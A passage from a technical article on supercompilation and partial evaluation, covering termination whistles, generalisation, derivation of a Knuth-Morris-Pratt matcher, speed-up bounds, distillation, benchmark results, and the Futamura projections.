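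Glück and Sørensen suggest checking the whistle only at configurations where the next step depends on an unknown value. Configuration 3 doesn't qualify, because its first argument is known to start with `x`, so driving continues to the fold. Any loop must pass through a step that depends on an unknown value, unless the program loops unconditionally. In that case the supercompiler may never stop, but they note that researchers in partial evaluation already accept this risk. Higher-order languages, in which functions can take other functions as arguments, need more checks. Hamilton points out in *On the Termination of Higher-Order Positive Supercompilation* that keeping only the expressions from just before the supercompiler replaces a call with its definition is enough in a first-order language but not in a higher-order one.

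### Generalisation

When the whistle blows, the supercompiler compares the new configuration with the ancestor embedded in it. If substituting expressions for the ancestor's variables produces the new configuration (making it an instance of the ancestor), the supercompiler folds and passes those expressions as arguments. Otherwise it usually generalises, replacing the ancestor with a less specific configuration that covers both. It then deletes everything below that point and resumes driving from there.

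The replacement should lose as little information as possible. Glück and Sørensen use the most specific generalisation, which keeps whatever the two expressions have in common and puts variables where they differ. For `d(b, b)` and `d(a(b), a(b))`, it is `d(x, x)` rather than `d(x, y)`, because each expression has two equal arguments. If the expressions have so little in common that the result would be a single variable, generalising is useless, so the supercompiler splits the new configuration into its outer call and its arguments and drives each part separately.

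In the `reverse` example, the two configurations are `reverse(xs, [])` and `reverse(xs', [a])`. They differ in the accumulator, so their most specific generalisation is `reverse(xs, acc)`, with the original empty list as the starting value of `acc`. Driving then gives:

```
reverse(xs, acc)
   |-- xs = []      : acc
   |-- xs = a : xs' : reverse(xs', a : acc)
                      (back to the top, with a : acc as acc)
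```

The whistle blows again at the last configuration, but this time it is an instance of its ancestor and the branch can fold. The residual program is:

```
r([], acc)     = acc
r(x : xs, acc) = r(xs, x : acc)
```

The program calls it as `r(xs, [])`. Apart from the function's name, this is the original program. Generalisation discarded the only information the supercompiler had about the inputs, which was that the accumulator starts empty. That fact could not have made this loop faster, but in another program the discarded fact might have allowed an optimisation.

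Generalisation cannot go on forever either, because each generalisation makes a configuration less specific, and a finite expression has only a limited amount of detail to lose. Together with Kruskal's theorem, this means the full algorithm always stops, provided it checks the whistle at every configuration.

The algorithm leaves several choices open. A supercompiler could generalise the later configuration instead of the ancestor, which would preserve the work already done on the ancestor's other branches. If several ancestors are embedded in the new configuration, it also has to pick one. The point where the whistle blows may not be the best place to generalise. The supercompiler in Krustev's *Optimizing Program Size Using Multi-result Supercompilation* (2020) considers generalising at each step of driving, before any whistle has blown. It continues both with and without generalisation,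 producing a set of residual programs to choose from.

### Preserving the program's behaviour

Driving takes the same steps that the original program would take, so each step preserves the program's meaning. Folding is harder to justify, because if a configuration could fold back to itself with no computation in between, the residual function would do nothing but call itself. Turchin therefore requires that no loop in the graph consist only of folds. He also argues that if the core operations are correct, a poor decision about when to stop or what to generalise can make the resulting program slower or larger, but not incorrect.

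A supercompiler can still change whether a program finishes. Jonsson and Nordlander give the example of a function that ignores its argument and returns `y`, applied to `fac(z)`, where the factorial function `fac` never finishes if `z` is negative. Outside-in evaluation returns `y` without computing `fac(z)`. In the many languages that compute arguments before calling a function, the original program runs forever when `z` is negative. A supercompiler that drives from the outside in would replace the whole expression with `y`, hiding the endless loop from the programmer. Turchin's supercompiler had this mismatch between driving order and evaluation order, so its output could finish when the original did not. Jonsson and Nordlander's algorithm avoids this by postponing an argument's evaluation only after checking that the function is certain to need it.

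### What each method carries forward

Two related methods do part of a supercompiler's work. Deforestation, which the computer scientist Philip Wadler developed, removes intermediate data structures and handles the example with three lists as well as a supercompiler does. Partial evaluation runs in advance the parts of a program that depend only on known inputs. It usually works from the inside out, so it generally leaves intermediate lists in place.

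The methods also differ in how much they remember about tests on unknown data. Sørensen, Glück and Jones (1996), in *A positive supercompiler*, compare them on a program that searches for a pattern in a text:

```
match(p, s) = loop(p, s, p, s)

loop([], ss, op, os)         = True
loop(p : pp, [], op, os)     = False
loop(p : pp, s : ss, op, os) = if p = s then loop(pp, ss, op, os)
                               else next(op, os)

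next(op, [])     = False
next(op, o : os) = loop(op, os, op, os)
```

The first two arguments of `loop` are the parts of the pattern and the text that it still has to compare. The other two are the whole pattern and the text from the current starting position. After a mismatch, `next` moves the starting position forward one character and restarts the comparison.

This wastes work. Suppose the pattern is AAB and the text starts with AAA. The program matches the first two characters, fails on the third, then goes back and compares the second character with A, although it has already matched that character to an A. In 1977 Knuth, Morris and Pratt published an algorithm that avoids going back. It first computes from the pattern how far to skip after each possible mismatch, then reads the text once from left to right. Its running time grows with |*p*| + |*s*|, the combined length of the pattern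 and the text, whereas the simple program can take time proportional to |*p*| × |*s*|.

A positive supercompiler derives almost the same matcher from the simple program when it is given the pattern AAB and an unknown text. Suppose it has followed a branch in which the first two characters match and the third, `c`, is not B. Driving has substituted the results of the successful tests everywhere, so `os` is now `A : A : c : ss`. The function `next` drops the first A and restarts on `A : c : ss`. The supercompiler can carry out the comparison of A with A in advance, so the residual program only has to test whether `c` is an A. If it is, the program has again just read two As, and the branch folds back to the earlier configuration for that situation. The residual function for it is:

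```
loopB([])     = False
loopB(c : ss) = if c = B then True
                else if c = A then loopB(ss)
                else if c = A then loopAB(ss)
                else loopAAB(ss)
```

The names show how much of the pattern remains, so `loopAAB` starts from the beginning. The program never goes back in the text.

The second test of `c = A` can never succeed, because the program reaches it only after the same test has failed. It remains because a positive supercompiler records only successful tests. If `c = A` succeeds, the supercompiler can substitute A for `c`, but no substitution can express that `c` is not A. Turchin's supercompiler stores failed tests as separate restrictions. Perfect supercompilation keeps all the information from both outcomes, so it can remove every branch that earlier tests make unreachable. The OCaml package page for *Mazeppa*, a recent supercompiler, shows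 a matcher for the same pattern with no redundant tests.

Deforestation does much worse because, in the branch where the text has a first character `s` and a remainder `ss`, it leaves the other copy of the text, `os`, as an unknown list. The residual program therefore has to examine the same characters again after a mismatch. Partial evaluation removes the pattern from the arguments, but it also keeps no information from the tests. Consel and Danvy got it to produce an efficient matcher by rewriting the simple program by hand to store the characters it had already matched. The rewritten program was no faster on its own, but it gave the partial evaluator the information it lacked.

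| Method | Results of tests it carries forward | Removes intermediate lists | Matcher it derives from the simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial evaluation | None | Not in general | Goes back after a mismatch |
| Deforestation | None | Yes | Goes back after a mismatch |
| Positive supercompilation | Successful tests | Yes | Knuth-Morris-Pratt, with some redundant tests |
| Perfect supercompilation | Successful and failed tests | Yes | Knuth-Morris-Pratt |

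The saving depends on the pattern. If the pattern is 99 As followed by a B and the text is all As, the simple program makes 100 comparisons at nearly every starting position. The matcher from positive supercompilation makes two for nearly every character, or about a fiftieth as many in total. With the pattern AAB, the simple program makes three and the matcher still makes two. The gain is a constant factor for any one pattern, but longer patterns can make that factor as large as one likes.

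Carrying more information also makes it harder to stop. Sørensen and colleagues give a function that goes through its first argument and then returns its second:

```
walk([], zs)     = zs
walk(x : xs, zs) = walk(xs, zs)
```

Given `walk(xs, xs)`, deforestation leaves the second `xs` unchanged, produces `walk(xs', xs)` and soon folds. Positive supercompilation replaces both copies of `xs` and produces `walk(xs', x : xs')`, then `walk(xs'', x : x' : xs'')`, and so on. The 1996 version had no generalisation and ran forever on this example. With Glück and Sørensen's whistle, positive supercompilation stops after the first step and generalises the two arguments to separate variables.

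### Proving facts about a program

Substituting a value everywhere also allows a supercompiler to prove simple theorems. Glück and Sørensen represent the number *n* as a list of length *n*, so that `append` adds two numbers and `[]` is zero. If `equal` tests whether two lists have the same length, the expression `equal(append(xs, []), xs)` represents the claim that *n* + 0 = *n*. When `xs` is empty, driving reaches `True`. When `xs` is `x : xs'`, both sides lose one element and the configuration becomes `equal(append(xs', []), xs')`, which folds back to the start. The residual program is:

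```
g([])     = True
g(x : xs) = g(xs)
```

No line returns `False`, so the claim holds for every *n*. The fold corresponds to the inductive step in an ordinary proof. The program still goes through the whole list before returning `True`, because the supercompiler has not replaced the function with a constant.

Turchin describes a similar experiment, in which he and his colleagues gave their supercompiler a function that tested whether 11011110 + *x* = 100010100 in binary, or 222 + *x* = 276 in decimal. The residual program returned true if and only if *x* was 110110, which is 54. Driving the function with *x* unknown had solved the equation, although the function itself could only check a proposed answer.

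## How much supercompilers gain and why they are rarely used

The supercompilers described so far can make a program faster by a constant factor, but they cannot improve the rate at which its running time grows with input size. Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard proved this for partial evaluation in 1992, and Sørensen proved it for positive supercompilation in 1994.

### The linear bound

A residual program follows the same path as the original, with some of the steps already carried out. Because the process graph is finite, only a limited number of steps can drop out before the residual program has to do something itself, such as test an unknown value or call a function. Every fold becomes a function call, so a run can't go round a loop in the graph for free. For every input *d*, the running times therefore satisfy

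*t*(original, *d*) ≤ *c* × *t*(residual, *d*)

The constant *c* depends on the program and on any inputs known in advance, but not on *d*. In the example with three lists, each pass through the first loop takes two pattern matches in the original program and one in the residual program, so *c* is 2 if we count matches.

The bound also holds for the pattern matcher, because the supercompiler produces the matcher for one fixed pattern, whose length is therefore a constant.

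The bound also assumes that driving evaluates calls in the same order as the original program. Otherwise the supercompiler could drop an unused argument that the original takes arbitrarily long to compute. Storing results would break the bound too. The obvious recursive program for Fibonacci numbers takes exponential time because it recomputes the same values. Saving each value would make the time linear, but folding reuses only the code for a configuration, not its result.

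Jonsson and Nordlander proved that whenever the original program finishes, the output of their supercompiler also finishes and makes at most as many function calls as the original. The proof doesn't cover running time, so it doesn't rule out a slowdown from larger code.

### Distillation

Hamilton's distillation, published in 2007, can improve the growth rate. The standard example is the naive way to reverse a list:

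```
nrev([])     = []
nrev(x : xs) = append(nrev(xs), [x])
```

Each call to `append` goes through everything reversed so far. For 1,000 elements, the program performs 501,501 pattern matches, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. A supercompiler that drives `nrev(xs)` gets `append(nrev(xs'), [x])`, then `append(append(nrev(xs''), [x']), [x])`, and so on. The whistle blows, generalisation separates the recursive call from the calls to `append` around it, and the residual program is still quadratic.

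Distillation decides when to fold and generalise by comparing process graphs instead of expressions. A simplified derivation shows why this helps. Take these two expressions, in which `a` is an unknown list:

```
append(append(a, [x]), ys)
append(a, x : ys)
```

Neither expression is an instance of the other, so an ordinary supercompiler can't fold one into the other. But driving produces the same graph for both, so they are interchangeable. In each case, if `a` is empty, the result is `x : ys`. Otherwise, the program outputs the first element of `a` and repeats the process with the rest.

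Now suppose that the transformer is driving `append(nrev(xs), ys)`. When `xs` has a first element `x`, it reaches `append(append(nrev(xs'), [x]), ys)`, which it can replace with `append(nrev(xs'), x : ys)`. That is an instance of the starting configuration, so the branch folds:

```
h([], ys)     = ys
h(x : xs, ys) = h(xs, x : ys)
```

The call `h(xs, [])` reverses a list of 1,000 elements with 1,001 pattern matches. The linear bound doesn't apply because one comparison of graphs removed a traversal whose length depends on the input.

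Distillation takes more computation than ordinary supercompilation. An ordinary supercompiler compares two expressions that it already has, but a distiller must first supercompile a configuration to obtain its graph, then compare that graph with earlier ones. Verbitskaia, Berezun and Boulytchev (2021) acknowledge in *An Empirical Study of Partial Deduction for miniKanren* that distillation can give more than linear speed-ups, but say there is no general way to predict how specialisation will affect a given program.

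### Measured gains

The largest early speedups reported were for interpreted programs. According to OCaml's *package mazeppa* (2024), the documentation of the Mazeppa supercompiler, Turchin took two interpreters, one for a Fortran-like language and one for Lisp, and supercompiled each together with a program it ran. Both programs became 40 times faster. Most of an interpreter's work is decoding the program, which a supercompiler can do in advance when the program is known. Most compiled programs don't run through an interpreter, so they can't gain speed this way.

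Turchin's line of work led to SCP4, a supercompiler for Refal written in Refal itself. Jonsson and Nordlander describe it as the best-known supercompiler in that tradition. Turchin also took part in Supercompilers LLC, a company that worked on a supercompiler for Java around 2000. Java programs constantly modify objects in memory, so the developers had to extend a method designed for a language whose programs do not. The Java supercompiler never became a standard tool, and its best-documented later use was in verification.

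Neil Mitchell wrote Supero, a supercompiler for Haskell. In 2010 he reported that some of his benchmark programs ran more than twice as fast with Supero and GHC, the main Haskell compiler, as with GHC alone. GHC is a strong baseline because its own rewrite rules already remove many intermediate lists. Max Bolingbroke and Simon Peyton Jones, one of GHC's principal designers, later built another supercompiler, which they hoped to use as an automatic phase of an optimising Haskell compiler. Krustev says they reported good results on a number of benchmarks, but GHC has not adopted supercompilation.

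Jonsson and Nordlander put their supercompiler into the compiler for Timber, a language that computes arguments before calling a function. They ran each of five small programs ten times and kept the best result:

| Program | Speed-up | Memory allocations before | Memory allocations after | Change in executable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining three lists | 1.18 | 270,035 | 180,032 | +1.5% |
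| Factorial of 3 | 1.03 | 9 | 9 | None |
| Flipping a tree twice, then adding up its leaves | 8.99 | 20,504 | 57 | +9.7% |
| Adding up the squares of a tree's leaves | 9.61 | 4,194,338 | 91 | +9.9% |
| Inner loop of a ray tracer | 1.51 | 60,021 | 17 | −0.6% |

The tree programs gained most because they had spent nearly all their time building trees only to take them apart again. In the list program, allocations fell by a third, in line with the earlier count of list cells, but the running time fell by only 15%. All five programs were textbook examples or extracts, chosen because they contain the kind of waste that supercompilers remove. The results show that the method can work on such code, but they are weak evidence of the average gain on a large application.

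In the factorial program, the whistle blew too early. The only input was the number 3, so the supercompiler could have computed the answer, 6. But its whistle treated all numbers as the same, so the call for 2 counted as a repetition of the call for 3. The supercompiler stopped after one step and left `3 * h(2)` to be computed at run time.

Mazeppa, written in OCaml, first appeared in July 2024. Its documentation says that it did as well as or better than Jonsson and Nordlander's algorithm on all their samples. The documentation also advises users to avoid heavy computation during supercompilation, and to supercompile modules separately and link the results rather than supercompile a whole program, which gives up optimisations across modules. The documentation in the 2025 edition of OCaml's *package mazeppa* has the same advice.

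### Code explosion

When an inner call depends on an unknown value, driving copies the expression around the call into every branch. This copying removed the intermediate list in the example with three lists. But if the copies don't lead to a simplification or a fold, they only make the program larger. Ten yes-or-no tests in a row can produce 1,024 versions of the code that follows them.

Driving can also duplicate arguments. Krustev uses an example that Sørensen attributed to Peter Sestoft:

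```
g([], y)     = y
g(x : xs, y) = f(g(xs, y))
f(w)         = B(w, w)
```

Here `B` is a constructor with two arguments. If the first argument of `g` is a known list of three elements, an ordinary positive supercompiler returns

```
B(B(B(z, z), B(z, z)), B(B(z, z), B(z, z)))
```

The output contains eight copies of `z`, and each extra list element doubles that number, so a list of 20 elements would produce more than a million. The original program stays the same size because `f` refers twice to a single argument, which a normal implementation computes once and shares.

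### A formula that the supercompiler has to solve

The SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas. *Solving SAT via Positive Supercompilation* (Hirrolot, 2024) presents a ten-line program that only evaluates a formula for given values, but a positive supercompiler solves SAT when it is applied to that program.

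The formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of variables or their negations joined by "or". The program turns it into a tree of tests, in which `If(x, m, n)` means "continue with `m` if `x` is true and with `n` if it is false". The line that joins a clause to the remaining clauses is

```
and(If(x, m, n), rest) = If(x, and(m, rest), and(n, rest))
```

This copies the rest of the formula into both branches. A clause with two variables can succeed in two ways. Either its first part is true, or the first part is false and the second is true. The remaining clauses follow each of these outcomes, so a formula with 18 such clauses has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, paths that satisfy every clause taken separately. Many of these paths are impossible because they require the same variable to be both true and false.

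For one set of values, the program follows a single path and performs at most 36 tests. The supercompiler has no values, so it must consider every path that could occur. Whenever it branches on a variable, it substitutes true or false throughout that branch, which settles later tests of the same variable and removes the impossible paths. For "*x* and not *x*", this leaves

```
g0(F) = F
g0(T) = F
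```

No line returns true, so no assignment satisfies the formula. Hirrolot also tried a formula with 15 variables and 18 two-part clauses. The residual program had 94 functions, and only three lines returned true. Removing impossible paths saved a great deal of work here, but if it always kept the work small, the supercompiler would solve SAT quickly.

Hirrolot's program is correct, runs quickly and looks ordinary. A compiler that supercompiled such code automatically could take exponential time, or produce an exponentially large program, to save at most a few dozen tests per run.

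### Compile time

Even without an explosion, the whistle is slow. Mitchell and Colin Runciman found that Supero spent most of its time testing for homeomorphic embedding. According to Jonsson and Nordlander, the known algorithm for this test takes time proportional to the product of the two expressions' sizes, and the supercompiler may have to compare each new configuration with all its ancestors. A branch with 1,000 configurations of 100 symbols each could need about half a million comparisons of up to 10,000 steps each, for a total of up to about 5 billion steps.

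The supercompiler for Timber increased compile times by only 10–15% on very small programs, but Jonsson and Nordlander expected the same problems as Supero on large ones. On one example, Bolingbroke and Peyton Jones's supercompiler spent 42% of its time keeping track of variable names. According to OCaml's page, this overhead is the main reason Mazeppa doesn't let functions take other functions as arguments.

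Making the whistle less sensitive can produce a faster program, but the supercompiler may then never finish. In August 2024 Mazeppa's developers changed the whistle to treat only equal integers as similar, which lets driving continue through a countdown such as the factorial of 3. By December 2025 they had changed the rule again, so that an integer counts as embedded in any integer at least as large. A countdown can still run to its end, but counting up sets off the whistle. The documentation had already stated that supercompilation would always finish, yet the same release fixed a case of "endless whistling and splitting", according to the change log in OCaml's *package mazeppa*.

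### Side effects and mutable state

Supercompilers tend to postpone a computation until they can determine how the program uses its result. In a purely functional program this is fairly safe, since the main danger is changing whether the program finishes. Avoiding this can rule out some optimisations. On an expression that builds two lists and pairs up their elements, Wadler's deforestation removes both intermediate lists, while Jonsson and Nordlander's supercompiler removes only the first.

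A supercompiler has much less freedom to transform programs that change memory. Suppose a program reads a counter into the variable `old`, sets the counter to 5 and then returns `old + 1`. If the supercompiler replaces `old` with the instruction to read the counter, the read happens after the change and the program always returns 6. Printing a message or reading a file causes a similar problem, because the order of such actions is part of the program's observable behaviour.

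Mutable memory also makes it harder to carry information forward. After a successful test of `x`, driving can substitute the result for `x` everywhere because `x` cannot change. But a memory location can change, so information about it becomes unreliable after a write through any pointer that might refer to it. The supercompiler must then either discard that information or use alias analysis, which has the same limits as in ordinary compilers. Most widely used languages allow such changes almost everywhere.

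### No forecast of the benefit

The same supercompiler made one of the Timber programs almost ten times faster and another barely faster. The speedup depends on which branches fold and where the whistle blows, and the only general way to find it out is to run the supercompiler. Verbitskaia and colleagues complain that researchers have done little to identify classes of programs that supercompilation would definitely speed up.

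Verbitskaia and colleagues also point out that work on these methods rarely considers how the residual program will run on a real system. A supercompiler removes steps, but the rules of the compiler that receives the result may no longer match the code. Earlier work found that supercompilation could interfere with GHC's optimisations. In their own field, miniKanren, a family of languages whose programs can also run backwards from results to inputs, some programs became slower after specialisation.

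Production compilers need passes with predictable compile times. Profile-guided optimisation and BOLT give modest gains, but they work on existing code in mainstream languages and seldom go badly wrong. OCaml's Mazeppa page calls unpredictability the major obstacle to wider use of supercompilation. That seems right for functional languages, but in C or Java, side effects would be a serious obstacle even if compile times were predictable.

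### Keeping the output under control

To limit the size of the output, Krustev's multi-result supercompiler tries a generalisation wherever driving might duplicate code. He measured the process graphs of the alternative results by their number of nodes:

| Example | Most generalised | Least generalised | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining three lists | 12 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Pattern matcher | 203 | 39 | 38 | 1,055 |
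| Symmetry of Boolean equality | 16 | 17 | 16 | 30 |
| Sestoft's exponential example | 15 | 37 | 15 | 57 |

An ordinary supercompiler would usually produce the least generalised graph. For Sestoft's example, generalisation makes the graph less than half as large, but for the pattern matcher, avoiding every duplication makes it five times larger, so no fixed policy would have been best for both.

The smallest graph isn't always the best program either. In Sestoft's example, the resulting program still had to go through the known list at run time. A graph with 17 nodes did that work in advance and also avoided the explosion. Krustev's search found it after he stopped counting nodes that only replace a call with its definition. This method requires a larger search, and the number of graphs can be exponential. Listing them all for the pattern matcher took too long, so Krustev used a compact representation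 that let him pick out the smallest without building the rest. He tested only a few small examples in a simple language.

Another approach is to give up when the results look poor. Bolingbroke and Peyton Jones's supercompiler can roll back and discard some of its work. A later version of Jonsson and Nordlander's discards the result for a program fragment if it saves too few steps to justify the size of the code. Both methods limit the harm from poor results, but the discarded work still takes time, and the supercompiler may abandon a fragment just before it would have folded. Krustev adds that the rules in both were tuned by hand, and that it isn't clear how to transfer the rollback rules to a different supercompiler.

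Mazeppa also lets programmers mark a function with `@extract`, which makes the supercompiler handle calls to it separately from the surrounding expression. In the SAT program, marking two functions, `and` and the one that builds the formula, is enough to prevent the explosion. But separating a call from its surroundings also prevents optimisations that depend on processing the two together. If `append` were marked, Mazeppa would keep the intermediate list in the example with three lists. A person or some other analysis therefore has to work out where the mark will help.

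Mazeppa partly automates this decision. Before supercompiling a program, it checks which functions can return a value with a known outer constructor. It copies the surrounding expression into the branches of a call only if the call can return such a value, because the surrounding code can then probably take the value apart immediately.

### Uses in verification

Using a supercompiler for verification avoids several of these problems. The residual program doesn't have to be fast or small, because its purpose is to show which results are possible. A user can also run the supercompiler once on a short model of a system instead of on every build of a large application.

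One use of supercompilers is to prove that two expressions are equivalent. Driving `append(xs, append(ys, zs))` and `append(append(xs, ys), zs)` gives the same residual program, which shows that the result doesn't depend on which adjacent pair of lists is joined first. Krustev's example of Boolean equality uses the same method as the earlier proof that *n* + 0 = *n* to show that "*x* equals *y*" always has the same value as "*y* equals *x*".

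Alexei Lisitsa and Andrei Nemytykh used SCP4 to check cache-coherence protocols, and Andrei Klimov did the same with the Java supercompiler. These protocols coordinate processors that keep their own copies of the same data. They must prevent conflicts such as two processors each holding a copy it may modify. The researcher writes a program that simulates the protocol and returns false if it reaches a forbidden state, then supercompiles it with the sequence of events and the number of processors unknown. If no line of the residual program can return false, the protocol model is safe for any number of processors, which testing cannot establish.

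If a line that returns false remains, the protocol may still be safe, because the supercompiler may have discarded the fact that makes that line unreachable. The user then has to find out whether the protocol can actually reach the forbidden state, or write the model differently and try again.

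## Program specialisers applied to themselves

Turchin's 40-fold speed-ups came from supercompiling an interpreter together with the program it was running. Partial evaluation can do the same job with simpler machinery. *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) describes how researchers in Copenhagen first got a partial evaluator to work on its own code in 1984 and what they gained from it.

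### Compiling with an interpreter

A specialiser takes a program with two inputs and a value for the first input, and returns a residual program that needs only the second. Jones and colleagues give the example of a program that computes *x* to the power *n* by repeated squaring. Specialised to *n* = 5, it becomes `x * ((x^2)^2)`, with no tests or recursive calls. Fixing *x* = 5 and leaving *n* unknown gains almost nothing, because *n* determines every step the program takes.

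Let Prog(A → B) be the type of program texts that take an input of type A and return an output of type B. A specialiser then has the type

spec : Prog(A × B → C) × A → Prog(B → C)

where A × B means a pair of inputs. If *r*(*b*) stands for the result of running program *r* on input *b*, a correct specialiser satisfies

spec(*p*, *a*)(*b*) = *p*(*a*, *b*)

An interpreter also has two inputs, a source program and the data for that program. Here is one for a tiny language with two instructions, which add 1 to a number or double it:

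```
interp([], n)            = n
interp(Inc : rest, n)    = interp(rest, n + 1)
interp(Double : rest, n) = interp(rest, n * 2)
```

Suppose the source program is `[Double, Inc, Double]` and *n* is unknown. The specialiser can do all the pattern matching in advance, since that depends only on the source program, and it returns

```
target(n) = (n * 2 + 1) * 2
```

The interpreter performs four pattern matches and three arithmetic operations to run this source program, while the residual program performs only the arithmetic. The specialiser has in effect compiled the source program into the language the interpreter is written in. This is called the first Futamura projection, after Yoshihiko Futamura, who published the idea in 1971.

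The gain depends on the source program. C-Mix, a specialiser for a subset of C, made an interpreted program for finding primes 6.8 times faster and an addition program 9.2 times faster. A loop of ten consecutive jumps became 20.3 times faster because the specialiser could follow the jumps in advance. A hand-written compiler can still do better. Jones and colleagues point out that a specialiser doesn't invent new data structures or a suitable target language, and that theirs did no register allocation. If an interpreter looks up variables by name in a way that depends on run-time data, the compiled program will also look them up by name.

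### The specialiser as its own input

The specialiser has two inputs as well, a program and a value. In the second Futamura projection, one copy of the specialiser specialises another copy to the interpreter. The result still needs a source program, and the equation for a correct specialiser gives

spec(spec, interp)(source) = spec(interp, source) = target

So spec(spec, interp) is a compiler. For the tiny language, it would look roughly like this after some tidying:

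```
compile(source)          = gen(source, "n")

gen([], code)            = code
gen(Inc : rest, code)    = gen(rest, "(" code " + 1)")
gen(Double : rest, code) = gen(rest, "(" code " * 2)")
```

The compiler has the same structure as the interpreter, but it outputs code for an addition where the interpreter performs one. Jones and colleagues found the same resemblance in a compiler that their specialiser generated from an interpreter for Turing machines, a simple theoretical model of a computer.

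The third projection specialises the specialiser to itself. The result, often called `cogen`, turns any interpreter into a compiler:

| Projection | Expression | Result | Type of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | spec(interp, source) | Compiled program | Prog(Data → Output) |
| Second | spec(spec, interp) | Compiler | Prog(Source → Prog(Data → Output)) |
| Third | spec(spec, spec) | Compiler generator | Prog(Prog(A × B → C) → Prog(A → Prog(B → C))) |

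The last type is not specific to interpreters, so `cogen` also works on other programs with two inputs. Given a general parser, which takes a grammar and a text, `cogen` returns a parser generator, which takes a grammar and returns a parser for that grammar alone.

### Why a fourth step changes nothing

Since `cogen` accepts any program with two inputs, it also accepts the specialiser. The same equation gives

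cogen(spec) = spec(spec, spec)(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = cogen

The compiler generator therefore produces an exact copy of itself. Futamura suggested calling this the fourth projection, and the Copenhagen researchers nicknamed it "the mixpoint", after their specialiser Mix. *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (Glück, 2009) proves that every compiler generator from the third projection reproduces itself, and that the third projection can produce every compiler generator that does so. The proof holds however good the specialiser is, so it covers even a trivial one that merely attaches the known input to the program.

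The process produces something new only when it receives a different specialiser. Suppose that `cogen` came from an old specialiser and a programmer has written a better one. Applying `cogen` to the new specialiser gives a second compiler generator, whose compilers produce code as good as the new specialiser's. Applying this second generator to the new specialiser gives a third, whose compilers are themselves code that the new specialiser would produce. One more application gives a compiler generator that is also code the new specialiser would produce, and further applications give the same output. Glück shows that only the last three specialisers supplied affect the result. Further improvement requires another new specialiser, which the process does not produce.

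In *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators*, Glück later reported that this three-step route was faster than the third projection. The route produced the same compiler generator that Gomard and Jones had obtained two decades earlier.

### Measured speed-ups

Jones and colleagues timed each projection on a Sun 3/50 workstation. Their specialiser was a 65-line program, the Turing-machine interpreter had 31 lines and the source program had four. They could produce each result in two ways:

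| Result | Slower method | Seconds | Faster method | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | interp(source, data) | 0.085 | target(data) | 0.010 | 8.5 |
| Compiled program | spec(interp, source) | 2.63 | compiler(source) | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| Compiler | spec(spec, interp) | 28.90 | cogen(interp) | 3.37 | 8.6 |
| Compiler generator | spec(spec, spec) | 59.30 | cogen(spec) | 7.13 | 8.3 |

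These speed-ups don't multiply, because each applies to a different task. Self-application made compilation faster, but the compiled program takes 0.010 seconds whether the specialiser or the generated compiler produced it.

The extra stages save time overall only if people use the results often enough. Specialising the interpreter takes 2.63 seconds and saves 0.075 seconds per run, so it saves time overall from the 36th run. Using the generated compiler instead gives a net saving from the fourth run. Generating the compiler directly takes 28.90 seconds and gives a net saving from the 13th program compiled.

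The gains also varied between specialisers. For the original Mix, Glück cites a speed-up of only about 1.6 for the last row of the table.

### Binding-time analysis

For more than a decade, Futamura's second and third projections remained theoretical. According to Jones and colleagues, early experiments used enormous amounts of memory and disk space but achieved little. The problem was how specialisers determined which computations they could do in advance.

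An online specialiser decides which operations to perform as it goes along, by checking whether it has the values each one needs. Suppose an interpreter keeps the names of the source program's variables in one list and their values in another. The names come from the source program, while the values depend on its input data. During compiler generation, neither the source program nor its data is available, so the outer copy of the specialiser can't settle any of the inner copy's checks and leaves them in the compiler. The compiler then checks whether the variable names are known every time it runs, although they always are. It is also needlessly general. Given the data but no source program, it could produce a program that runs any source program on that data.

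The Copenhagen group moved these decisions into a separate phase, binding-time analysis. This phase uses information about which inputs will be available, but not their values. It marks each variable and operation as static if the specialiser can compute it in advance, or dynamic if the residual program must compute it. Specialisers that rely on such marks are called offline. The marks are part of the interpreter's text, so the outer specialiser can read them and remove the checks. When Lars Ole Andersen changed an offline specialiser into an online one, the compilers it generated became two to three times larger and two to six times slower.

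Even with the marks, some information seemed to be missing. The specialiser keeps a list of places in the interpreter that it still has to process. During self-application, the next place on the list depends on the source program, so it and nearly everything that depends on it count as dynamic. The interpreter has only a fixed number of places, so the group rewrote the specialiser to compare the unknown place with each of them in turn, which makes the place known within each branch. This rewriting is so common in the field that people call it "The Trick". For the Turing-machine interpreter, only three of the 15 places needed a branch.

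The group also made the language much simpler. The specialiser in the timing experiment handled only assignments, jumps and tests, and left many details to helper functions written in Scheme. Jones and colleagues advise anyone attempting self-application to cut the language "down to the bare bones" first, because loops, pattern matching and deep nesting can cause problems.

Offline specialisers were easier to specialise partly because they did less. Binding-time analysis has to allow for every possible source program, so it marks an addition in the interpreter as dynamic if its operands might be variables. A compiler generated this way therefore won't fold `1 + 2` into 3, and Jones and colleagues knew of no generated compiler that did constant folding. Many later researchers abandoned self-application and wrote compiler generators by hand.

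### Jones optimality

An interpreter adds a layer of work between a program and the machine. To test whether a specialiser can remove the whole layer, Jones proposed using a self-interpreter, an interpreter for a language written in that same language. Specialising it to a program *p* gives

*p*′ = spec(selfinterp, *p*)

*p* and *p*′ are written in the same language, so their running times can be compared directly. A specialiser is Jones-optimal if *p*′ is at least as fast as *p* for every program *p* and every input. Several specialisers have passed this test with natural self-interpreters, returning *p* itself apart from renamed variables and reordered parts. The specialiser in the timing experiment came close but didn't pass.

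"Optimal" refers only to the removal of interpretation. If *p* sorts a list inefficiently, a Jones-optimal specialiser may return the same inefficient program. A specialiser could also pass the test by recognising the self-interpreter and returning *p* unchanged, even if it did nothing useful with any other program.

Removing a layer matters most when one interpreter runs on top of another. If each of two layers makes a program ten times slower, together they make it a hundred times slower. Specialising the lower interpreter to the upper one removes one layer, and specialising the result to a program removes the other. Jesper Jørgensen used this approach to generate a compiler for a functional language similar to Miranda. The programs it compiled ran faster than those from a commercial Miranda compiler.

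### Metasystem transitions

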